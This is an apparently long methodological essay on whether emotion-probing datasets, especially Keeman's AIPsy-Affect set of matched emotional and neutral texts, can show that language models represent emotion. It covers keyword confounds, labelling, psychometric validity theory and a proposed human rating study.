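# Construct validity of emotion-probing datasets for language models: what matched texts can and cannot show

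## How texts are used to look for emotion inside a language model

Emotion probing is a family of methods for studying what a language model represents about the emotion in a text. Researchers give the model texts with and without emotion, record the numbers it computes while processing them, and test whether they can use those numbers to distinguish emotional texts from unemotional ones, or one emotion from another. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used this kind of evidence to report that language models hold structured internal representations of anger, grief, joy and other emotions. These reports concern what a model computes about a text, which is a separate matter from whether it feels anything.

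### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, so a layer turns the vector *h* into *h* + *a* + *m*, where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the feed-forward part. These running totals, one vector per token, make up the residual stream. Activations are the values computed inside the network, whether in the residual stream or in one of the parts.

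A language model produces one residual-stream vector per token at each layer, so researchers have to decide which vectors will represent a text. The six models examined in Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* (2026) range from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector, to Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector. In Gemma, a text of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,200 vectors, or about fifteen million numbers. Keeman put each text into a question-and-answer format and used the vector at the colon after "Answer". *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, used one layer out of 32 and averaged the vectors of all tokens from position 50 onward.

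### Probes, emotion vectors and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The method is older than the interest in emotion. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review, already treats it as one of the prominent ways of analysing language models. The usual probe is linear:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation vector for a text, *w* is a vector of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The product *w* · *h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts the sum *w* · *h* + *b* to a number between 0 and 1, which the researcher reads as the probability that the text has a given label, such as "emotional". Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives high values to the texts with that label and low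 values to the others. A probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training texts, so it can fit almost any labelling of those texts. For this reason, only its score on texts kept out of training is worth reporting.

Probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether they could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this period produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network requires care.

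An emotion vector involves no training of a classifier. The researcher averages the activations over all texts labelled with one emotion and subtracts an average over some reference texts:

*v*(anger) = *μ*(anger) − *μ*(reference)

Subtracting a reference mean from the mean activation for an emotion gives a direction *v* in activation space, and the product *v* · *h* measures how far a new text with activation *h* lies along it. *Reading Between The Lines* uses 125 stories written by a language model for each of 23 emotions, 2,875 in all, and subtracts the mean over all 23. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) works with eight emotions and subtracts the mean of the other seven. Both references give the same direction when applied to the same texts. With eight emotions, leaving the target out of the reference only makes the vector 8/7 as long.

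The choice of reference texts matters more. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses six emotional versions of each event and subtracts their mean to cancel out what the event itself contributes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) removes from each vector the part that lies in a subspace computed from 40 neutral stories. After all these subtractions, any difference between the anger texts and the reference texts stays in the vector, whether or not it is anger.

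Researchers commonly score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random positive case a higher value than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two emotional texts the values 0.9 and 0.4, and two neutral texts the values 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of an emotional and a neutral text, the emotional text has the higher value in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every emotional text ranks above every neutral one. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, emotional texts at 0.52 and 0.51 and neutral texts at 0.49 and 0.48 would also give an AUROC of 1, although their values barely differ.

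Other techniques change activations instead of reading them. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add a vector, such as an emotion vector, to the residual stream while the model processes or writes text. In ablation, they remove a component or direction and see what the model does worse without it.

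### What a probe may have found

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) describes the standard protocol as three steps: select a corpus of texts labelled by emotion, extract the model's activations, and show that the labels can be recovered from some structure in the activations. Researchers then interpret that structure as the model's representation of emotion.

If a probe separates "I am furious" from a neutral sentence, the model may have formed a representation of anger, or it may have only registered the word "furious". The probe would score the same either way. According to Keeman, commonly used corpora such as GoEmotions (labelled Reddit comments) and crowd-enVENT (a crowdsourced corpus) do not help to decide between these explanations, because their texts name the emotion. The ambiguity also affects anything built on the result. For example, a steering vector made from texts full of the word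 "desperate" might push a model towards desperation or towards the vocabulary that surrounds the word.

Keeman calls the two readings inconsistent, which overstates the case. A model can respond to both the word and the anger, and the question is then how much of the score each accounts for. Not every study leaves the words in, either. *Reading Between The Lines* forbade its story-writing model to use the target emotion's name or a direct synonym. But removing the words rules out only one rival explanation. Stories of anger without anger words may still differ from their comparison texts in topic, length, how much happens, or whether they are about something bad. Any of these is a confound if it varies with the emotion and could produce the same result.

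### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before anyone probed a language model. An anxiety questionnaire produces a score, but nobody can observe anxiety directly to check that score. Anxiety is the construct, the property the researcher wants to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct rather than of something else.

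In the classic account of construct validity, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that it measures something else, such as academic aspiration. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add further findings. The test correlates 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or value orientation. The high correlations are what we would expect from a theory of anxiety, and the negligible ones count against academic aspiration. Similarly, a probe's success on a set of texts is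 a fact about those texts, and the claim that the probe measures emotion needs further evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl tie such findings together with a "nomological network", the system of laws that connects a construct to observable things and to other constructs. A researcher has to state this network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

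Cronbach and Meehl also insist that validity is a matter of degree. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. They also distrust correlations that are too high. An intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since children of different ages should overlap in intelligence. The same warning applies to probes with perfect scores, but not straightforwardly, because an author writes the stimuli to fall into two groups, while people don't divide so neatly.

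Cronbach and Meehl's theory needs one adjustment for emotion probing, because their constructs are attributes of people. Here the emotion belongs primarily to the text, and the claim being tested is that something inside the model varies with it. The texts and the model can fail separately. The model may not represent the emotion in good texts, or the texts may be unable to show that the model represents emotion well.

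Later theorists disagreed about what validity is a property of. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick treats it as a property of the meaning given to a score, never of the test itself. He names two threats to validity. A measurement may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, or too broad and include variation unrelated to it. One form of the second threat is construct-irrelevant easiness, in which extraneous clues in the material let some people answer correctly without using the ability being tested. The word "furious" in an anger text is such a clue. On Messick's view, it makes little sense to call a set of texts valid or invalid. One can only ask whether there is enough evidence for a particular conclusion drawn from a particular model's activations on those texts.

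*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler but stricter definition, by which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the outcome. Correlations alone cannot establish this, so Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score. Psychologists can seldom follow that process inside a respondent. Researchers who study language models can rewrite a text so that its emotion changes and little else does, and can also alter the model's activations. The stricter definition is therefore workable for emotion probing, although it is no easier to settle whether the attribute exists.

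Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this body of theory to computing. They argue that people in the field tend to confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the concrete procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is software that selected patients for US programmes for people with complex health problems. The software used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care, but Black and white patients with comparable needs had had very different costs, and only 18 per cent of the patients selected by one such system were Black. Jacobs and Wallach point out that computer scientists mostly check how well a system predicts cases outside its training data. That check would not have caught the error, because a system can predict cost accurately and still mismeasure need. It also does not catch a probe that has learned the wrong thing from texts that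 all share the same flaw.

Jacobs and Wallach's scheme divides construct validity into seven aspects, two of which are clearly useful for emotion probing. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, though they caution that agreement among unvalidated measures gives false security. Discriminant validity is separation from measures of different constructs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the scheme to language models that grade other models' answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

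### AIPsy-Affect

In April 2026, Keeman, a clinical psychologist at Keido Labs, released AIPsy-Affect, a set of 480 short English texts for separating emotion from emotion words. He presents it as a tool and claims no new finding about models. All the texts are in the third person. The emotional ones cover the intense forms of psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion appears in six kinds of situation: financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving responsibility, inheritance and public witness. In one rage text, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the matching neutral text, the same man looks over the same fund, which has grown by four per cent.

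| Split | Texts | Composition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 192 | 8 emotions × 6 domains × 4 texts, without words that name the target emotion | The emotional stimuli, at peak intensity |
| Neutral | 192 | One partner for each clinical text, with the same characters, setting and objects and about the same length | Comparison within pairs |
| Moderate | 48 | 8 emotions × 3 domains × 2 texts, without neutral partners | Comparison of stronger with weaker emotion |
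| Complex neutral | 48 | Vivid descriptions without human stakes, such as a lathe machining brass | Test of whether a probe responds to rich narrative instead of emotion |

Keeman wrote all the emotional texts himself and checked the wording with lexicons and an automatic classifier.

The set grew out of the 96 texts without emotion keywords, each with a neutral control, that Keeman used in *Whether, Not Which* in March 2026. He reported that affect detection on those texts remained almost perfect in six models, while emotion categorisation got somewhat worse.

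AIPsy-Affect has twice as many emotional texts at peak intensity as the older set (192 versus 96, by Keeman's counts), although Keeman describes it as a fourfold extension. The number of domains rises from three to six, but each combination of emotion and domain still has four texts, the number he blames for the weak statistical power of some of his earlier analyses. The extra domains do help distinguish a response to rage from a response to stories about money.

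### The links in a claim

When researchers use texts like these to claim that a model represents an emotion, the claim depends on five successive steps, and strong evidence for one cannot make up for a failure in another.

1. The text carries the emotion. The author's label is an intention, and readers may find disgust, or nothing much, where the author meant rage.
2. The emotional and neutral texts differ only in emotion. Other differences that run through the whole set offer other explanations of the result.
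3. The probe reads that difference. A high score can also come from something accidental in the texts or in the way the researcher trained and tested the probe.
4. The model uses what the probe finds. Information can sit in the activations, available to a classifier, and play no part in what the model writes.
5. The result holds for other texts, by other authors and about other situations, and not just for the few hundred in the set.

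## Which emotion a text is supposed to carry, and who decides

When a text is labeled with rage, the rage may belong to any of several people. The label may record what a character feels or what the writer felt about the events. It may also record a reader's response, meaning either the emotion the reader recognizes in the text or the emotion the reader feels. These can differ, because a reader can see that a character is furious and feel only pity for him. If a language model wrote the text, the label may just repeat the emotion word in the model's instructions.

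The writer's and readers' labels often agree, and then it hardly matters which one a researcher uses. But *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis* (2023) gives "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" as an example where they differ. Most readers thought the writer felt sad, but the writer had felt proud. A researcher who trains a probe on the writer's label trains it to detect pride in this sentence, and counts it as an error if the probe detects the sadness that most readers inferred.

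### How the corpora got their labels

The labels in GoEmotions come from readers. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues) describes the dataset as 58,009 Reddit comments that crowdworkers labelled using 27 emotions. The average comment has 13 words, so the crowdworkers often had to infer a stranger's feelings from a single sentence.

In crowd-enVENT, the main label comes from the writer. Each crowdworker received an emotion and described an event that had caused it, so the label existed before the text. This produced 6,600 descriptions. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), which reuses the corpus, describes a second phase in which five readers judged each of 1,200 descriptions, guessing the writer's emotion and rating their own confidence from 1 to 5. Few corpora allow researchers to compare the writer's label with readers'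 guesses. However, because the label records the writer's emotion, many texts labelled "no emotion" describe dramatic events that left the writer unmoved, and these would make poor neutral examples for a probe.

Shu and colleagues built their own corpus, EXPRESS, from Reddit posts in which writers name their own emotions. They searched for phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word, hid the word, and asked 14 language models to restore it. The corpus has about 33,700 posts and 251 emotion words. Shu and colleagues argue that these labels are more authentic than an outsider's guess, since nobody prompted the writers or gave them a list to choose from. This is a good argument that the labels reflect the writers' own feelings, but it gives less reason to think the words are exact, because people who write "I feel depressed" may mean anything from diagnosed depression to brief boredom.

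In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to sort 300,000 Reddit comments into six emotions and a neutral class. A large share were labelled neutral, so they had the model rewrite some of these to express an assigned emotion at a strength from 1 to 5, and write about 60,000 new posts to order. The model then classified its own rewrites and new posts. Fewer than a quarter of the fear texts in the final corpus (6,794 of 29,990) are unaltered Reddit comments.

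Zhang and Zhong call the labels from Qwen3-32B "reference labels" because no human assigned them. Their probes recovered these labels with 81 per cent accuracy from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, and with 77 per cent accuracy from Llama 3.1-8B. These figures measure agreement with Qwen3-32B, and people might agree with it more or less often than the probes did.

The labels for the stories in *Reading Between The Lines* also come from the instructions given to a model. Sofroniew and colleagues built probes from stories of this kind, and Keeman quotes their warning that such probes "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

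The labels in AIPsy-Affect record only which emotion the author intended. Keeman writes that his texts "evoke" emotions, which suggests the reader's feelings, but in many of them the person who most obviously feels the emotion is a character. The father who finds the college fund empty is presumably enraged, while a reader may feel sorry for him. The loathing texts seem to work differently. Keeman mentions that they may contain dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem". Someone who talks like that need not loathe anything, and a bystander or the reader is more likely to feel the loathing. If so, the eight labels don't all refer to the same person's emotion, and a model that followed only the characters' feelings would look worse at recognising loathing than rage even if it understood both equally well.

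### Which list of emotions

Plutchik's scheme arranges eight basic emotions in opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. Keeman's list uses their intense forms, such as rage for anger, admiration for trust and vigilance for anticipation. He kept the scheme for continuity with earlier work and warns against extending results to other schemes.

The eight emotions in *Whether, Not Which* do not all match the labels in crowd-enVENT, the corpus from which Keeman took ten texts per emotion for the keyword-rich set. Crowd-enVENT has labels for twelve emotions, but anticipation is not one of them, and Keeman does not say what label the ten anticipation texts originally had. He also used the corpus's anger texts to represent rage, although its creators had asked only for events that caused anger, of any strength.

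Many psychologists describe emotions by where they fall on a few dimensions instead of sorting them into a list of categories. The usual two dimensions are valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Rage and terror are similar on both, since each is unpleasant and high in arousal. Some models add dominance, the sense of being in control, which is high in rage and low in terror.

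Appraisal theory holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is pleasant, who caused it, and whether anyone can control it. In ratings that the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth published in 1985, anger and guilt were both unpleasant (0.85 and 0.60 on their scale), but people felt much more responsible for the event when they were guilty (1.31) than when they were angry (−0.94). For the crowd-enVENT dataset, writers and readers rated 21 such appraisals. These ratings help explain the disagreement about the funeral, because the sad reading went with a lack of control over events and the proud reading with having control.

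Appraisals would suit AIPsy-Affect, since its texts are meant to convey emotion through situations alone. Raters could report who caused the loss of the college fund and whether the father can do anything about it, without choosing between "rage" and "grief". But people agree on some appraisals much more than on others. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (2020), three annotators rated 1,001 event descriptions. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.31 for attention.

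That low figure matters for vigilance, which is mainly a way of paying attention. Rage has an object and a valence, but a night nurse can be vigilant whether she watches a monitor in dread or because it is her job. Keeman describes the category as "neutral-positive", which doesn't fit someone standing guard against a threat. Plutchik lists vigilance with rage, but it is doubtful that most readers would call it an emotion.

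Most accounts count admiration as an emotion, but treating it as the peak of trust is a problem because one can admire a rival without trusting him. *Mapping the Content Landscape of Self-transcendent Emotional Experiences* studies admiration alongside love, awe, compassion, elevation, gratitude and being moved, which seem more closely related to it than rage or terror. A claim about admiration needs comparisons with gratitude and awe, which AIPsy-Affect does not provide. A researcher who wants to claim that a model separates emotional from neutral texts in general should check that the result holds without the vigilance texts.

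### Whether the categories are real

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects fixed emotion categories. An angry person may shout, cry, go quiet or smile, and their heart may or may not race. Barrett argues that decades of research have found no pattern in the face, body or brain common to all cases of anger and absent from other emotions. She thinks the brain constructs each case from bodily sensations and learned concepts, and that a culture's emotion words help form those concepts.

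Theorists of basic emotions reply that a category can be real even if its members vary. Paul Ekman describes each basic emotion as a family of related states that share a theme, such as the obstruction of a goal for anger. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp pointed to experiments in which electrically stimulating particular sites deep in the brain consistently made animals attack or flee. Barrett answers that attacking is a behaviour, and that people are often angry without attacking and can attack without being angry.

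Keeman cites Barrett's account with approval to explain why emotion words help models sort texts into categories, yet his study uses Plutchik's fixed categories. The two can be combined, because a researcher can ask whether a model has learned "grief" as English speakers use the word and leave open whether grief is a natural kind. But the choice of account affects who can decide which emotion a text carries. If anger is a fixed biological state, an expert could in principle be right about a text when most readers are wrong. If it is a concept that people in a culture share, a label is correct almost entirely because they agree on it, and one author's judgement is only one person's reading. Barrett's view therefore makes ratings by other people more important for a set like AIPsy-Affect.

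### How far readers agree

To support his method, Keeman cites research on verbal vignettes, short texts that describe an emotional situation. He reports hit rates (the percentage of participants who chose the intended emotion label) above 80 per cent and intensity ratings between 65 and 90 per cent for anger, grief and fear. The figures come from *Development and Validation of Verbal Emotion Vignettes in Portuguese, English, and German* (Wingenbach, Morello and colleagues, 2019). Participants in that study read 40 first-person texts of about three lines each, imagined themselves as the narrator, chose one of eight labels for what they felt, and rated the feeling's intensity from 0 to 9.

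| Intended emotion | Portuguese (229 readers) | English (59) | German (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 88 | 69 | 88 |
| Disgust | 90 | 81 | 78 |
| Fear | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| Sadness | 89 | 78 | 74 |
| Happiness | 90 | 83 | 90 |
| Gratitude | 92 | 81 | 84 |
| Guilt | 77 | 73 | 83 |
| Neutral | 86 | 80 | 86 |

Only the Portuguese readers exceeded 80 per cent on all of anger, fear and sadness (the study has no category for grief). The intensity range Keeman gives also comes from the Portuguese readers. In English, the language of AIPsy-Affect, the hit rate for anger was 69 per cent. Differences between the samples may explain some of this gap. The Portuguese readers were university students, close in age to the people who wrote the texts, and an attention check had removed 72 of the original 301. Wingenbach and colleagues excluded nobody from the English and German groups, so careless answers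 may have lowered those figures.

The averages also describe only texts that survived selection. Wingenbach and colleagues rewrote every pilot text whose emotion fewer than 80 per cent of readers recognised, and in the main study they dropped the weakest of the five texts in each category. Including the fifth anger text lowers the English hit rate for anger from 69 to 64 per cent.

Forced choice also makes the results look better, because readers who felt humiliated or betrayed had to pick the nearest of the eight labels. Wingenbach and colleagues partly corrected for readers favouring certain labels with an "unbiased hit rate", which multiplies the hit rate by the share of a label's uses that were correct. English readers chose "anger" for 69 per cent of the anger texts, and about 85 per cent of all their "anger" answers were for those texts, so the unbiased rate is about 59 per cent. The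 correction cannot identify emotions that were missing from the list.

The study shows that a few lines about a situation can convey a specific emotion to most readers, but it does not establish this for texts that its participants never read. Wingenbach and colleagues' disgust example is a dead rat full of maggots, which few people would confuse with anger. In Keeman's AIPsy-Affect, the loathing texts include moral disgust at someone who has committed a financial betrayal, and the rage texts include theft by a trusted person. Readers may well find these hard to tell apart.

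### Why a high probe score cannot validate the labels

Neither AIPsy-Affect nor its predecessor reports ratings by a human panel. Keeman calls this a limitation of the earlier set, but says his checks for emotion words, the variety of situations and the open release of the texts mitigate it. He also argues that the probes' near-perfect detection "confirms the models find them emotionally significant".

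This last argument assumes what it needs to prove. Keeman's study uses the texts to test whether models detect emotion, which requires the texts to be emotional already. Suppose the texts labeled emotional moved no one but all reported that something had gone wrong, while the neutral texts reported that everything was in order. A probe trained on Keeman's labels would learn to detect trouble and could reach the same AUROC of 1.000.

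The high score shows that the labels follow some real difference between the two groups of texts, but it doesn't show that the difference is emotion. A score near 0.5 would have been a reason to doubt either the texts or the model. The same limit applies to the eight categories. Probes on the earlier set distinguished them with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99, but they might score this high if the grief texts tended to mention deaths and the rage texts tended to mention thefts, regardless of what readers felt about either.

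AIPsy-Affect adds more independent evidence, from a classifier trained on GoEmotions, which contains human judgements of other texts. On average, the classifier gave Keeman's emotional texts a 0.44 probability of being emotional and his neutral texts 0.24. But its top choice was the intended emotion in only 5.2 per cent of cases, below the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing among its seven classes. Keeman concludes that the classifier cannot identify the intended emotion from the situation alone. Another possible explanation is that the texts don't convey the emotion he intended, and only human readers can decide between the two.

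Keeman's training gives his judgement some weight, since clinicians have to recognise grief in people who do not name it. For some of his texts, a panel would add little. One from the earlier set describes a table laid for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph beside a small urn. Few readers would probably miss the grief. His judgement carries less weight for vigilance and loathing, and for the difference between peak and moderate intensity, which he also set alone.

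### A panel study that would settle the labels

Keeman plans to have several clinicians validate the texts. Because clinicians have similar training, they could agree with one another where other readers would not, so the panel should consist mainly of ordinary readers of English. If 30 people rated each of the 480 texts and each person read 32, the study would need 450 raters, about as many as the 429 who judged 45 short sentences in *Validation of Affective Sentences*. No rater should see both texts in a matched pair, because the contrast would reveal the purpose of the study. Raters should not know the intended labels either. In earlier work on event descriptions, annotators agreed substantially more about appraisals once they had seen the writer's emotion, which suggests that a visible label biases judgements towards it.

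Each rater would first say, in their own words, what the main character feels and what they themselves feel. They would then choose from a list of the eight emotions, "no emotion" and "something else". The open questions come first because a list can influence the answer, and a reader who would have written "worried" may choose "vigilance" if the list includes it. Two coders who did not know the intended labels would sort the free answers into categories, using rules fixed in advance. They would have to decide, for example, whether "betrayed" counts as rage or only describes what happened. After the list, raters could also score valence, arousal and intensity, which would test the distinction between peak and moderate texts.

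Fleiss' kappa would summarise agreement among the raters:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree on a text, averaged over texts, and *P*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If pairs agreed 70 per cent of the time and raters used all ten options equally often, κ would be (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.67. The researchers should calculate κ separately for the emotional texts, because half of the set is meant to be neutral and easy agreement on those texts would raise the overall figure.

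Kappa doesn't show whether the raters agree with the author, since they could all say that a rage text is about grief. Ekman found a similar gap when Japanese and American viewers judged facial expressions. Agreement within the two groups was 0.79 and 0.86, but only 0.57 and 0.62 of the judgements matched what the person in the picture had felt, with chance at 0.50. The panel study therefore also needs the hit rate for both the character's emotion and the reader's. A diversity score for each text would identify the ambiguous ones. *Validation of Affective Sentences* uses Simpson's index, the probability that two randomly chosen raters gave different answers. For "That was priceless", 77 per cent of raters chose amusement and 17 per cent happiness, and the index was 0.37.

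The researchers should publish the rule for dropping texts before they collect any ratings. A reasonable rule would keep a text if at least 70 per cent of raters chose the intended label and the same emotion was the most common free answer, and would keep its neutral partner if at least 70 per cent chose "no emotion". If either text failed, the researchers would drop both. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but a stricter one can exclude too many texts. At 80 per cent, all five of Wingenbach and colleagues' English anger texts would have failed. Since some texts will pass by luck, a new group of raters should then judge the remaining texts, and the researchers should report the new group's figures.

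Language models would be cheaper than a panel of people. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had several models rate words and images that people had already rated. GPT-4o's average ratings of words on five emotions correlated between 0.89 and 0.93 with the human averages. Models agreed least with people on arousal, where correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, and their ratings of any one item always varied less than people's did. A panel of models would therefore tend to understate the disagreement that a panel is meant to measure. Using models to certify texts for a study of language models would also bring back the circularity in Keeman's defence.

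## Removing emotion words from the texts

Even when every reader agrees about the emotion in a text, a probe may respond only to a word that names it, a problem called the keyword confound. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman claims that the texts used in recent work on emotion in language models, including GoEmotions and crowd-enVENT, all contain words that mark the target emotion.

### How often the older corpora name the emotion

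The criticism is only partly true of crowd-enVENT. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) explain in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* that each writer completed a sentence beginning "I felt anger when/because", or the same words with another emotion. They chose this format partly to reduce writers' need to name the emotion. They also started from the observation that people often convey an emotion just by reporting an event. "The tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away" contain no emotion word, yet the first suggests relief and the second sadness.

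Some writers named the emotion anyway. Before showing 1,200 of the texts to readers, Troiano and colleagues replaced every form of the prompted emotion's name, and its synonyms, with three dots. In the anger texts, for example, they masked "furious". They used further rules to catch misspellings. They report that readers could still detect the emotions reliably.

*Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (Sosea and Caragea, 2025) calls a text explicit if it contains a word that the NRC Emotion Lexicon associates with the text's own label. The lexicon links about 14,000 English words to Plutchik's eight emotions. Of 3,067 GoEmotions test comments, BERT, an older and much smaller language model, classified 1,745 correctly, and 886 of those were explicit. The comments it misclassified included about half as many explicit ones, so roughly 43 per cent of all the test comments were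 explicit. This is a rough guide to how many comments name their emotion, because the lexicon includes many words that are associated with an emotion but don't name it. It also has no category for gratitude, so it could miss a "thank you" that gives the label away.

Even if only 43 per cent of the emotional texts contain emotion words, those words could distort a result. If no neutral text contained any, a probe that detected only emotion words would rank 43 per cent of the emotional texts above every neutral text and guess about the rest, for an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.72. Emotion words alone could therefore explain a score of 0.7 on such a corpus, but not one of 0.95. Researchers can calculate this limit for an existing corpus by counting the texts that contain emotion words, without writing new texts.

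Keeman describes the comparison texts he took from crowd-enVENT as keyword-rich but doesn't say how many of them name their emotion. They also differ from his own texts in other ways. Crowdworkers wrote them about their own lives, and the topics weren't controlled, whereas he wrote his in the third person about situations he had planned. Any of these differences could explain a gap in a model's performance between the two sets.

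The masked texts from crowd-enVENT would make a cleaner comparison, because each differs from its original only in the missing words. They would suit emotion categorisation better than affect detection, since the dots in "I felt... when I passed the exam" show that an emotion word was removed, but not which one.

### The rules for AIPsy-Affect

Keeman's main rule is that no emotional text at peak intensity may contain a word that names its target emotion, or a close synonym. A rage text may not include "furious", "livid", "seething" or any other adjective for anger. The rule also bans related forms, such as "fury" and "furiously", and phrases that effectively name the emotion, such as "lost his temper".

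He wrote each text under this rule, then checked it against a word list he had assembled from the NRC lexicon and keywords for Plutchik's emotions. He also ran VADER, a program that scores a text's sentiment by combining ratings of how positive or negative its words are, to catch strongly positive or negative adjectives that the list had missed. He rewrote every flagged text until, in his judgement, the emotion came entirely from the situation.

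In the rage text about the college fund, the father has thrown the papers on the floor. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. Keeman's rule allows these details, although a reader can infer anger from the thrown papers almost as easily as from "lost his temper". Any such rule has to draw a line somewhere between naming an emotion and describing its signs, and Keeman's permits conventional signs.

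As written, the rule also covers only a text's own emotion, so a rage text could mention fear. The rule for the 96 older texts excluded all emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states. But in *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman reports only that the "overwhelming majority" of those texts had no matches in his keyword lists. He kept all 96 in the larger set, which he reports contains no emotion names.

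In the experiments with the older texts, the prompt reintroduced emotion words in two examples that preceded every text. Because the examples never changed, they could not by themselves separate emotional texts from neutral ones, but they might have primed a model to detect emotion. Keeman removed the examples in a test with one of his six models, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and its scores hardly changed. This addresses the concern for one of the smallest models, but the examples may still have affected the larger ones.

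### Three checks on the finished texts

Keeman ran three tools on the finished set. Two of them, VADER and the NRC lexicon, were likely to give good results because he had already used them to find texts that needed rewriting. The third, the small transformer classifier trained on GoEmotions, takes word order and context into account.

Keeman compared the 192 emotional texts with the 192 neutral ones using the Mann–Whitney test. Its statistic, *U*, counts the pairs of one emotional and one neutral text in which the emotional text scores higher. There are 192 × 192 = 36,864 pairs, and dividing *U* by this number gives the AUROC. He reports this AUROC for VADER and for the classifier, but calls it "rank-biserial *r*", which is a different measure.

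| Tool and score | Emotional texts | Neutral texts | *p* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, overall sentiment | more negative | less negative | 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.69 |
| NRC, share of negative words | 0.013 | 0.009 | 2.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.61 |
| Classifier, probability of emotion | 0.439 | 0.236 | 2.63 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.73 |

VADER, which mostly adds up ratings of single words, gave the emotional text the higher sentiment score in only 31 per cent of pairs, so always picking the more negative text as the emotional one would be right 69 per cent of the time. That score of 0.69 is within 0.05 of the contextual classifier's, which counts against Keeman's conclusion that a contextual model can detect the emotion in these texts while methods that depend on emotion keywords cannot. VADER also separates Keeman's emotional texts from the neutral ones better than it separates the keyword-rich texts from the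 neutral ones (0.63), probably because the pleasant and unpleasant emotions in the keyword-rich set partly cancel out.

Keeman gives two reasons why VADER's result does not mean that emotion words leaked into the texts. First, he checked the 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER recognised in them, and none names an emotion. The most frequent were "hand" (40 times), "block" (23) and "clean" (16), while "wrong" appeared 10 times and "death" and "died" 8 times each. Second, leaked emotion words should have given texts about pleasant emotions positive scores and texts about unpleasant ones negative scores, but VADER's scores tend to show the reverse. The median is −0.450 for amazement and −0.190 for admiration, both pleasant, but slightly above zero for rage, grief and loathing.

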